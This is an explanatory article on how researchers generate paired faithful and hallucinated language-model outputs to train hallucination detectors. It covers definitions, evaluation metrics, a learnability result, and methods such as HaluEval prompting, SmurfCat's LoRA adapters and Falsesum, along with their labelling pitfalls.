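# Generating paired faithful and hallucinated model outputs to train hallucination detectors

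## Why detectors need labelled wrong outputs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting one word after another. The text usually reads well even when it is wrong, and researchers call the wrong parts hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a second model that labels outputs, or parts of them, as faithful or hallucinated. Developers use detectors to filter answers before a user reads them and to measure how often a model errs.

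Detectors learn from labelled examples of right and wrong outputs, and the wrong ones are hard to find. Researchers have therefore used language models to generate them, often in pairs of one faithful and one hallucinated output for the same input. Before generating a wrong output, they have to decide what it will be wrong about.

### Wrong about the source, or wrong about the world

Suppose a model has to summarise this text: "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889. It remained the tallest structure in the world until 1930." Here are three candidate summaries.

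1. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and was the world's tallest structure until 1930.
2. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and was the world's tallest structure until 1950.
3. Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower, which opened in Paris in 1889.

Summary 1 is faithful, because the source supports every claim in it. Summary 2 contradicts the source. Summary 3 doesn't contradict the source, but it contains an unsupported addition, the builder's name. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the common technical names, "intrinsic" hallucination for a contradiction and "extrinsic" hallucination for an unsupported addition. The plainer terms avoid confusion, because "extrinsic" now has a second meaning. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the HalluLens benchmark applies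 the word to responses with no support in the model's original training data.

Summary 3 also happens to be true. An output is faithful if its source supports it and factual if it is true, so it can be either one without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that answers "1998" is correct but unfaithful to the source, while one that answers "2001" is faithful but wrong.

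The word has shifted between these two senses. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, researchers first used it in machine translation, for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and extended it to false statements in general as models began to answer questions without a source. They propose that an output hallucinates if it makes at least one claim that is false relative to a reference the evaluator has chosen, such as a document, a database or the real world. Claims of unknown status do not count, so Summary 3 is not a hallucination under this definition unless the evaluator declares the source to be a complete account of the matter.

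*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts an unsupported detail as a hallucination even when it might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. The corpus contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives documents and has to answer from them. Niu and colleagues reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date. They added a separate tag for possibly true details so that anyone who disagrees with this choice can exclude them.

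Under the broadest definition, an output is hallucinated if it contradicts its source, adds something the source does not support, or states something false. Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions in RAGTruth, so whether a definition includes them determines the label on a large share of the data.

### What a detector takes in and gives out

A typical detector takes in a source, sometimes a question, and an output to check, but detectors differ in what they return. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their own labelled data to read a source and a response and write out the hallucinated spans. Other detectors return a single probability. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, uses small classifiers that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on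 the way to an answer) and counts a probability of 0.5 or more as a hallucination. In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that it also matters whether a detector judges a whole response, a span of words or a single claim. Span labels can usually be combined into a verdict on the whole response, but that verdict alone does not show where the error is.

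Researchers might score a detector on 100 outputs, 20 of which are hallucinated. The detector flags 25 outputs, and 15 of those are hallucinated.

- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.67.

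Plain accuracy would be 85%, which sounds better, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 80%. Its recall would be zero, and so would its F1. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on the share of outputs that are hallucinated. A detector that flags everything scores 0.33 on this set, where the share is 20%, but 0.67 on a set where it is half. RAGTruth seems to include a similar case. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to check short descriptions of restaurants and bars, it caught every hallucinated one, with a precision of 64.3% and an F1 of 78.3%. But 68.6% of such descriptions in the corpus contain a hallucination, so flagging all of them would have worked about as well.

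AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated output above a random faithful one. For example, two hallucinated outputs might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated output scores higher in five of the six pairs (all except 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. In *PARALLAX* (2026), twenty-two detection methods all scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and none was significantly better than chance.

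### Why correct examples alone are not enough

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector cannot, in general, learn from correct text alone. Correct text is plentiful, but developers therefore also need to collect or invent mistakes.

Their model is a game between a learner and an adversary. A "language" is a subset of a countable set of possible statements, and represents the statements that are true in one possible world. The learner knows a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the truth. It also picks a set G, which represents everything the language model under test might output. The language model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

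At each step the adversary reveals a member of K. It can choose any order and repeat members, but must eventually reveal every one. The learner, which has unlimited computing power, can check whether particular statements belong to G or to any candidate language, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It wins if all its guesses are right from some finite step onwards.

The theorem is that a list of languages allows a winning detector exactly when it allows *identification in the limit*, meaning that a learner given the same stream of correct examples could eventually name K and never change its answer. Few lists meet this condition. E. Mark Gold posed the identification problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin characterised the solvable cases in 1980.

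An example in Gold's style shows the problem. Suppose the true language K is either the set of all whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … or one of the finite sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. The model under test outputs every number, so it hallucinates if K is finite but not if K is the full set. The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly. The learner must eventually answer "hallucinates", because otherwise it would fail when K is {1}. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner gives that answer again, then 3, and so on forever. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and the model never hallucinates, yet the learner answers "hallucinates" infinitely often. It fails because correct examples can never rule out that K contains more numbers than have appeared so far.

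(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with a different list, in which the i-th language holds the multiples of i, and state that no detector exists for it. That appears to be a slip. The greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far settles on i as soon as i itself appears, and this identifies the language. The theorem does not rest on the example.)

One half of the proof shows that a learner able to identify K can also detect hallucinations. It identifies K, then searches all possible statements for one that is in G but not in K. The other half shows that a learner with a detector can identify K. The learner discards every candidate language that lacks an example it has already seen. This step cannot remove candidates that strictly contain K, so the learner also runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were the language model's output. The detector eventually flags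 any candidate that strictly contains K as hallucinating. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is K.

Karbasi and colleagues show that detection becomes possible for every countable list of languages if the adversary must go through all possible statements, including false ones, and label each as true or false. The proof takes a few lines. The learner answers "hallucinates" as soon as it sees a statement that is labelled false and belongs to G, the set of the model's outputs. If the model hallucinates, G contains such a statement, and the adversary will eventually reach it. If the model doesn't hallucinate, G contains no false statements, so the learner never gives that answer.

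This second theorem gives a good reason to want labelled wrong examples, but it doesn't show how many a detector needs or whether invented ones will work. The learner in the theorem can succeed by looking statements up, because the stream eventually contains every false statement. A practical detector gets a few thousand examples and has to judge outputs it has never seen. The learner also gives one verdict on the whole model, while a practical detector judges one output at a time.

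Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples are needed, and whether detection still works when some statements labelled "false" are actually true. Their own strategy fails if even one true statement is labelled "false" and the model under test can output it, because the detector then never stops classifying the model as hallucinating. A different strategy might tolerate such errors. The question matters for machine-made training data, because a model asked for a wrong answer sometimes gives a right one.

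In later work on a related problem, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*) examine when a learner can identify the truth from pairs of one true and one false statement, without being told which is which. Pairs can help against corrupted data. If exactly one statement in the world is false, every honest pair contains it, and a corrupted pair can be recognised because it leaves that statement out. A learner can then tolerate any finite number of bad pairs, whereas one bad item in a stream of supposedly true statements is enough to make it fail. If the number of bad pairs may grow without limit, however slowly, any two candidate truths become impossible to tell apart. With a fixed percentage of wrong labels, the number of errors also grows without limit as the dataset grows, although no adversary chooses the errors in a real dataset.

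In experiments, label errors have done real but tolerable harm, less than in the worst case. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a detector on TRIVIA+, their benchmark of questions with long source documents. The detector's F1 was 0.663 with clean training labels and 0.631 after they flipped 15% of the labels at random. Errors drawn from dissenting human annotators lowered it by about the same amount.

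### Why natural errors are scarce

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on the mistakes models make anyway as a source of wrong outputs, because these mistakes are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are costly to annotate.

In RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its answers to 989 questions with retrieved passages, while the smallest Llama 2 model hallucinated in 510. At GPT-4's rate, a researcher would have to label about 20,000 answers to find 1,000 with hallucinations, and in RAGTruth two people read every response. Because hallucination rates differ between models, the two OpenAI models account for only about a tenth of the corpus's hallucinated responses, so a detector trained on it learns mostly from the mistakes of the four weaker models.

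Filtering questions helps somewhat in collecting wrong outputs. To build TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues put questions to a large commercial model and kept those where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, because they expected such answers to be wrong more often. They then gave the same questions to two smaller models and sent all the answers to annotators, and 35% of the resulting examples were hallucinated. They acknowledge that the filter may miss subtle errors that keep most of the right wording, though detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap.

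Better models make the shortage of labelled errors worse. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied errors in optimization modelling, where a language model turns a problem described in words, such as a delivery schedule, into equations and solver code. They ran 13 models on 484 problems and had experts label all 6,292 results. Error rates ranged from 14.9% for Kimi-K2.5 to 86.6% for a small Qwen model. They left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro because these models would have made too few errors to study. Harder problems would make these models fail more often, but experts also find such problems much harder to check, so the strongest models' errors are the most expensive to label.

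### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

If waiting for mistakes is too slow, researchers can provoke them or write them. Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by where their errors come from. Natural errors arise when a model does its ordinary task, and someone labels the output afterwards, as in RAGTruth. Semi-natural errors are also the model's own, but researchers set up conditions that make them likely. For PsiloQA, for example, they withheld the passage a model would need to answer the question. Synthetic errors are written deliberately. To build HaluEval, researchers had a language model generate hallucinated responses and then filtered them.

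These categories overlap. Chen and colleagues count TRIVIA+ as natural because nobody altered the outputs. But they chose its questions because one model had probably failed on them, and Belikova and Rykov count that kind of deliberate selection as semi-natural.

Moving from natural to semi-natural to synthetic data gives developers more control over the errors, but the data tends to resemble ordinary use less. Natural data contains whatever errors the models happened to make. Semi-natural data over-represents the kind of failure its setup provokes. Synthetic data can cover chosen error types in equal numbers, but it may carry traces of the process that produced it, and Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector that scores well on it may not do as well on real failures.

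Synthetic data provides matched pairs of faithful and hallucinated outputs. Qiu and colleagues start from a passage they take to be correct and have a language model change a chosen span, such as a date or a person's name. The original serves as the faithful output and the altered version as the hallucinated one, and the edit supplies both the label and the location of the error. They made about 42,000 pairs this way. But some types of error are hard to produce deliberately. For OptArgus, Li and colleagues tried to plant errors of 83 types in correct solutions, aiming for 30 examples of each. They reached that target for 35 types, but could not construct a single clean example for 25 others.

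## HaluEval: prompting a model for plausible wrong answers

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 30,000 correct outputs from existing datasets and had ChatGPT write a plausible wrong counterpart for each. They meant the pairs to test whether language models can recognise hallucinations, but the same method also produces training data for detectors. Later work on synthetic errors has often adapted this method.

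HaluEval has 10,000 pairs for each of three tasks. The correct outputs are answers, replies and summaries written by people, which the datasets already contained.

| Task | Source of the correct output | Kinds of error requested from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Reference answers in HotpotQA | Contradicting the background passage; misunderstanding the question; answering too generally or too specifically; drawing a conclusion the passage doesn't support |
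| Dialogue | Replies in OpenDialKG | Replacing a name with a similar one, a dissimilar one, or one of a different type |
| Summarisation | Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail | Adding true but unsupported information; adding false information; contradicting the document |

HaluEval also includes a smaller set of ChatGPT responses generated without any instruction to make errors. Li and colleagues sampled three responses to each query in a large public set, kept the 5,000 queries whose responses differed most, and had three people check one response per query. The checkers found hallucinations in 977 of these responses, or 19.5%. The rate for ordinary queries is probably lower, because the researchers chose queries they expected to produce hallucinations.

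### One question, two prompts

The first prompt begins with an instruction for ChatGPT to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". It then lists the kinds of error in the table, each with worked examples, and ends with a new question, its background passage and its right answer. In one worked example, the question is which US highway gives access to a certain road in Kentucky and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70".

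One question used in the procedure was about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre, an English theatre, in 1972.

1. HotpotQA supplies the question, the background passage and the right answer, "Conservative".
2. The researchers put all of this into the first prompt and send it to ChatGPT in one go. ChatGPT writes a wrong answer.
3. They then give ChatGPT the same instructions in instalments, making sure it has mastered each part before going on. ChatGPT writes another wrong answer.
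4. A second prompt shows ChatGPT both candidates and asks for the best and correct one. The worked examples in this prompt each pair a right answer with a wrong one, such as Highway 60 with Highway 70, and choose the right one.
5. Here both candidates should be wrong, so ChatGPT picks whichever looks more like a right answer. The winner goes into the dataset as the hallucinated answer.

In this case the selected answer was "Labour Party". Li and colleagues don't give the other candidate, but an answer like "the Whig Party", which dissolved in the nineteenth century, would probably have been rejected.

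The second prompt is a good way to get difficult examples, but because it asks for the correct answer, it favours any candidate that is correct by accident. If ChatGPT had written "the Tories" in step 2, the second prompt would probably have selected it, and a right answer would have entered the dataset labelled "hallucinated". Neither step checks that the selected answer is wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generated data still needs quality control.

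### How worked examples steer the errors

Few-shot prompting means including worked examples in a prompt. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a person can write the handful of examples it needs in an afternoon. It works because a language model continues the text it receives. If the prompt contains several questions, each with a right answer and a subtly wrong one, the most likely continuation for a new question is another subtly wrong answer.

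The examples also specify details that an instruction leaves open. A model told only to give a plausible but incorrect answer about the Kentucky road could name a different highway or invent a history for the road. The highway example narrows the options by keeping the form of the right answer and changing one number. A developer who wants a detector for wrong dates can supply examples with wrong dates.

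The method gives less control over the mix of errors. HaluEval's prompts present the kinds of error as alternatives, and the resulting errors are unevenly split among them. In dialogue, 8,330 of the 10,000 wrong replies replace a name with a similar one, as in the worked example that credits Steven Spielberg with Christopher Nolan's films. In question answering, 5,102 of the wrong answers are "too general or too specific".

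That second figure is a problem for the labels, because an answer can be too general and still be true and supported by its source. "A federal highway" would be a poor answer to the Kentucky question, but it wouldn't be a hallucination under any of the definitions in the previous section. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,102 are true and supported.

A model may also fail to produce the error it was asked for. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) generated wrong answers about US company filings in nine categories, such as wrong numbers and invented regulations, and checked each one in a separate pass. Between 66.3% and 100% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the category. Without the check, up to about a third of the examples in a category would have been mislabeled.

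### People wrote one side and ChatGPT the other

People wrote HaluEval's correct answers, and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. A detector trained on these pairs can therefore do well by learning to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, without learning anything about hallucination.

The easiest clue is length. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) rejected HaluEval for its own set of benchmarks partly for this reason. It reports that wrong answers in the question-answering part average 66 characters and correct ones 14. (Friel and Sanyal mistook the correct answers, which are HotpotQA's reference answers, for ordinary ChatGPT output.) About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the wrong ones do. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the wrong answers and falsely flag 10% of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%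 on a balanced set.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prompt that limits the wrong answer to "about 5 more words" than the right one. But many right answers are only a word or two long, so five more words can triple their length, and the wrong answers' average of 66 characters suggests that ChatGPT often exceeded the limit. The Royal Spa Centre pair is misleading about length because its two answers, "Conservative" and "Labour Party", both have 12 characters.

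More recent measurements support this. *PARALLAX* reports an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval for a baseline that compares the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers. A detector in use has no reference answer, but the wording of the answer alone can do much to identify hallucinations. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found that a simple word-frequency classifier that saw only the answer reached 0.84 on HaluBench, a collection of question-answering tests in which HaluEval is the largest part.

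This seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found when they tested language models on the pairs. ChatGPT classified only 62.59% of the question-answering examples correctly, although it had written the wrong answers itself, and GPT-3 did no better than chance. They suggested that the wrong answers were hard to spot because they looked so much like the right ones. But the models they tested were only prompted, not trained on HaluEval, so they had no opportunity to learn that short answers in it are usually correct. A detector trained on thousands of these pairs could learn this and find the same examples very easy to classify.

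Part of ChatGPT's difficulty was that the test didn't show it the background passage. When the researchers supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia, its accuracy rose to 76.83%.

Length can be a real clue to hallucination. On ordinary answers from Llama and Mistral models, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of response length did about as well as much more elaborate detectors. Longer answers may be wrong more often, if only because they contain more claims. But the length gap in HaluEval is far larger than a detector could count on in practice, where a chatbot writes right and wrong answers in much the same style.

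Human-written and model-written answers differ in more than length. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, point out that a detector can use any consistent difference in style, such as tone, as a shortcut. They applied HaluEval's method to replies from OpenDialKG and compared the wrong replies with the human ones, using the average of three measures of distance between collections of text. The distance was 0.362, against 0.256 for wrong replies that a model had written to match the human style. Detectors trained on the HaluEval-style replies also did worse on errors from other generators than detectors trained on the style-matched replies.

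Having one model write both the faithful and the hallucinated answers isn't enough to make their lengths match. Chen and colleagues examined PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about company filings in which a single Llama model wrote both. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A quarter of the faithful answers have at most two words, while the shortest hallucinated answer has 28. The model apparently treated the two requests as different writing tasks.

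HaluEval treats every human-written output as faithful, but these outputs can also contain unsupported claims. In one of its own worked examples, the document describes a neglected chameleon that a dog walker found at "Marl Park". The "right" summary says the chameleon was found in Cardiff Bay, which the document never mentions. This is probably true, but the summarisation prompt lists true information that the document doesn't support as the first kind of error to generate.

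### Later uses of prompting

Prompting remained popular after HaluEval because it is inexpensive and easy to adapt to new tasks. The SmurfCat team, for example, used GPT-4 with few-shot prompts to write paraphrases for a 2024 competition.

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 Eloquent Lab* (Dürlich, Gogoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes HalluciGen, a shared task at the CLEF 2024 conference that tested whether models can both write and detect hallucinations. Each model first wrote one correct and one hallucinated paraphrase or translation of a sentence. It then had to identify the hallucinated version in pairs prepared by the organisers and in pairs written by the competing models. The organisers scored the writing step with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. By this measure, 98% of GPT-3.5's correct English paraphrases followed from the source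 and 80% of its hallucinated ones did not. GPT-3.5 did less well at detection. Its best F1 on English paraphrases was 0.73, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4-turbo. A model can therefore write usable errors without being good at detecting them, much as ChatGPT did in HaluEval.

Some models could hardly write errors. When the organisers asked a small Llama 2 model for incorrect English-to-French translations without giving it worked examples, only 8% of the results counted as wrong. When the prompt listed possible errors, such as a changed date or an added negation, the figure rose to 23%. They couldn't get Tower, a translation model, to mistranslate, perhaps because its developers had optimised it for accuracy. These figures are approximate because the inference model also makes mistakes (its F1 at detecting hallucinated English paraphrases was 0.90), and Dürlich and colleagues warn against ranking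 models or prompts on automatic scores alone.

Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used prompted errors to train a system from Airbus. They built it for a competition to mark hallucinated spans in answers, where the organisers provided no labelled training set. They took questions from MKQA, a multilingual dataset, retrieved relevant Wikipedia passages, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question. They then used a few-shot prompt to have Gemini insert a hallucination into its own answer. This produced about 48,000 samples, 12,000 each in English, German, Spanish and French. Because the wrong answer is an edited version of the original, both come from the same model and share most of their wording, unlike the pairs in HaluEval.

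Kobus and colleagues trained two detectors on this data and compared them with Gemini itself, which they prompted to find the spans directly. They scored each by intersection over union, the amount of text that both the detector and the reference labels marked divided by the amount that either marked. With retrieved passages, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.54 over the four languages, the same as the much larger Gemini, though it scored higher in French (0.63 to 0.50) and lower in Spanish (0.39 to 0.53). Matching Gemini's average is encouraging for synthetic data because the competition's answers did not come from the team's own prompts. But Kobus and colleagues note that the detectors still need testing on a set with a substantial share of fully correct answers, so it remains unclear how often they raise false alarms.

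The Hallucination Diagnosis Generator starts from raw text, so it needs no existing questions or answers. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (January 2026) sampled 4,500 Wikipedia documents and had one model write tasks about them (summaries, logic problems and mathematics) and another write the answers. They then created errors by replacing names and details in summaries, changing a step in a chain of reasoning, or removing from the source the facts that an answer relied on, which leaves the answer unchanged but unsupported. They also replaced exact figures with vague ones, such as "nearly 4,000" for 3,900, which not everyone would call a hallucination. Four models, including the existing detectors Lynx and MiniCheck, then checked whether each label was right, a step that HaluEval did not include. The resulting dataset has 18,453 samples, of which 5,999 are hallucinated.

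Liu and colleagues used these samples to train a detector from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it for correct verdicts and for locating the errors. They scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated outputs and the F1 for faithful ones. It averaged 79.65 over seven test sets, compared with 77.25 for Lynx, a model twice its size. Qwen3-4B scored 76.74 before the training, so the synthetic data added about 3 points. Letting the model reason before answering had already raised its score by almost 12 points.

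On HaluEval, Lynx scored 86.96 and the new detector scored 83.96, although the paper's abstract claims that the new detector leads. Neither result means much because the HaluEval answers differ in length. The rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more should reach about 92% accuracy, compared with 87% for Lynx.

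## SmurfCat: one adapter for correct outputs, one for wrong ones

A prompt has room for only a few worked examples, but developers with a few hundred labelled outputs can train the generator on them so that it imitates real systems' errors. In *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024) did this with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model. They trained the adapters in pairs, one to generate faithful outputs and the other to generate hallucinated ones. They also prompted GPT-4 for both kinds of output and concluded that the adapters worked better.

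### The SHROOM competition

SmurfCat was an entry in SHROOM, a competition that Mickus, Zosa and colleagues organised and described in *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024). Participants received short English outputs from three kinds of system and had to classify each as hallucinated or not. MAL-TO's *SHROOM trial set*, a copy of the organisers' practice data, includes an example from each kind of system.

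- **Definition:** A system had to define "arborolatry" as it appeared in a sentence. The reference definition was "The worship of trees", and the system wrote "The study of trees". All three annotators called this a hallucination.
- **Paraphrase:** A system turned "When'd you last see him?" into "When did you see him?" All three annotators accepted it.
- **Translation:** A system translated a rude French phrase for not caring about something as "I have nothing to do with it". Two of the three annotators called this a hallucination.

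The paraphrase omits the word "last", but SHROOM allows omissions. An output is hallucinated only if it contains something the reference text does not support.

The competition had a model-agnostic track and a model-aware track, in which participants could also inspect the model that wrote each output. The organisers released 30,000 unlabelled outputs per track for training. They had labels for only 4,000 outputs, each decided by a majority of five annotators. Of these, 1,000 were for validation (choosing between methods) and 3,000 were for the final test.

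The annotators split three to two on about 30% of the labelled outputs. In one example from Mickus and colleagues, a system defined "j", in a sentence about smoking, as "A cigarette", while the reference was "A marijuana cigarette". Three annotators called the output a hallucination and two did not, presumably because they disagreed about whether "cigarette" on its own implies tobacco.

These split decisions limit how well any detector can score. A detector that was right on every clear case and guessed on the rest would reach an accuracy of about 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. The best entries scored 0.847 in the model-agnostic track and 0.813 in the model-aware track. Always answering "not hallucination" would have scored 0.593 and 0.633. The organisers' baseline, a prompted Mistral model, scored 0.697 and 0.745.

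The training set had no labels, so a detector could not be trained on it directly. But it contained tens of thousands of reference texts, and a generator could write new correct or wrong outputs for them on request.

### How a LoRA adapter works

Rykov and colleagues wanted six generators, one for each combination of task and label. Fully fine-tuning a model six times would produce six complete copies of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), avoids this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them.

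A language model consists largely of matrices, or grids of weights. Each one multiplies a list of numbers x to produce another list. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

where W stays fixed and training changes only the matrices A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA is therefore the same size as W. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets how strongly the correction counts.

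For example, if W is a 3×3 matrix and r is 1, then B is a column of three numbers, say 1, 0 and 2, and A is a row of three, say 3, 1 and 4. Their product is a 3×3 matrix with the rows (3, 1, 4), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 8). Storing B and A takes six numbers instead of nine, but every row of the product is a multiple of A. A low rank restricts the correction to simple patterns like this one, which Hu and colleagues found are usually enough to adapt a model to a new task.

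The saving grows with the size of the matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of added weights as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. For a 4096×4096 matrix at rank 16, the setting SmurfCat used, the figures are:

- original weights: 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216
- added weights: 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072

The adapter is 128 times smaller than the matrix it modifies. SmurfCat also set α to 16, which made α/r equal to 1 and left the correction unscaled.

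Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is therefore zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before until the examples change B and A. To switch adapters, a developer subtracts the current adapter's BA from W and adds the new one's.

This makes LoRA attractive for generating paired outputs. The faithful and hallucinated generators share all their original weights, so they have the same vocabulary and general knowledge. Any difference between them comes from the adapters, the instructions they receive, or chance in sampling. In HaluEval, by contrast, a human wrote one output in each pair and ChatGPT wrote the other. But PHANTOM showed that a shared model doesn't guarantee a matching style, and here each adapter can also pick up phrasing from its own training examples.

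### Falsesum: learning to make errors from correct summaries

In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) had already trained a generator to write incorrect news summaries without using any examples of incorrect summaries.

They extracted phrases about who did what from each article and its human-written summary. They then blanked out parts of a summary sentence and trained T5, a small language model, to restore the sentence using a shuffled list of these phrases. To produce an error, they removed the correct phrases from the list, so T5 had to fill the blanks with something else. For example, T5 turned "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

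A control code in the input, either "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", determined whether the same T5 model misused facts from the article or added new ones. In training, examples with the code "intrinsic" kept the right phrases in the list, so T5 learned to take its material from there. Examples with the code "extrinsic" left those phrases out, so T5 learned to invent plausible material.

Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the generated summaries by hand. The error matched the code in 94% of the "intrinsic" cases but only 65% of the "extrinsic" ones, probably because copying from the list is easier than inventing. Some summaries contained no error, so the label was correct for 86% of the "intrinsic" summaries and 81% of the "extrinsic" ones.

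Detectors trained with Falsesum data still did better than those trained with data from FactCC, which creates errors by fixed rules such as swapping names. Utama and colleagues added 100,000 Falsesum examples to a general dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors trained on this mixture averaged 74.2 on four sets of real summarisation errors, compared with 69.0 when the added examples came from FactCC. Pairing helped slightly, since the average fell by 1.1 points when the researchers kept only the faithful or the false version of each summary.

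### Training the six adapters

Falsesum learned from hundreds of thousands of correct summaries. SmurfCat had real errors to learn from, but fewer than 200 for each task.

Rykov and colleagues first turned all three tasks into paraphrasing. Their adapters received only a reference text and wrote a new version of it, so the translation adapters were not given the foreign sentence and the definition adapters were not given the word being defined. Each adapter learned how a system's output differs from the reference, either when the output is correct or when it is wrong.

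The base model was LLaMA2-7B. The team trained each adapter on between 132 and 211 outputs from SHROOM's systems, all with the same human label. They put the instruction "Paraphrase" before each faithful example and "Provide an incorrect paraphrase" before each hallucinated one.

In standard LoRA training, A and B change so as to maximise

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍₁₎ … y₍ₜ₋₁₎)

summed over the words (strictly, the word fragments) of every example. Here x would be the instruction and reference text, and y the output that the SHROOM system wrote. The adapter thus makes each word of a real output more likely, given everything before it.

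The instruction helps because LLaMA2 can already interpret "incorrect paraphrase" to some extent before training. This is useful with so little data. The team trained in batches of 32, so one pass through 132 examples updated the weights only five times. They then read samples from different stages of training and chose the best version of each adapter by hand.

The SmurfCat team switched between correct and wrong outputs by changing the adapter. Unlike Falsesum's control codes, the instructions did not select the kind of output, because each adapter was trained on only one instruction and had no training to respond differently to the other. The team suggests that a single adapter trained on several tasks might do better, because it could learn from more examples.

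The trained adapters generated 103,262 outputs for the references in SHROOM's unlabelled training set. Both adapters for a task were run on that task's part of the set and produced similar numbers of outputs, so most references probably received one output from each.

### Prompting GPT-4 for the same thing

The team used GPT-4 only for the paraphrase task. The prompt for wrong paraphrases describes several ways to introduce a hallucination and gives five examples, each with a source, a correct paraphrase, an incorrect one and an explanation of the error. In one example, the source is "I have a permit", the incorrect paraphrase is "I have a permit to carry it", and the explanation is that "to carry it" was added. In the same prompt, the team told GPT-4 to think of several candidates, explain them and choose the best. This method produced 7,439 hallucinated paraphrases. The team also obtained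 6,279 faithful ones from GPT-4.

The prompt counts leaving out important information as a hallucination, but SHROOM's annotators judged only whether the reference supported the output's content. If GPT-4 followed the prompt by dropping a detail, it produced a faithful output labelled "hallucinated". One of the explanations is also misleading. For the source "A lot safer that way" and the output "That is a safer way to travel", it places the main error in "That is", although the unsupported addition is "to travel".

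Rykov and colleagues also list a prompt for correct paraphrases in their code repository, but it asks GPT-4 to judge paraphrases rather than write them. They may have pasted in the wrong prompt.

### What the generators wrote

The following samples come from the paper's appendix.

| Generator | Input | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation adapter | I'll talk to Tom today. | I'll talk to John tomorrow. | Hallucinated |
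| Translation adapter | He was mistaken for his younger brother | He was taken for his brother. | Faithful |
| Paraphrase adapter | My job? | My job is to carry out the trash. | Hallucinated |
| Paraphrase adapter | A word of advice. | Give me some advice. | Faithful |
| Definition adapter | Delicious. | (scrambley) A scrambley dish. | Hallucinated |
| Definition adapter | Causing the air to be hot. | Hot. Something that is hot. | Faithful |
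| GPT-4 | Mrs Green, you have the floor. | Mrs. Green, you own the flooring. | Hallucinated |
| GPT-4 | That cannot be in our interest! | It's not beneficial for us! | Faithful |

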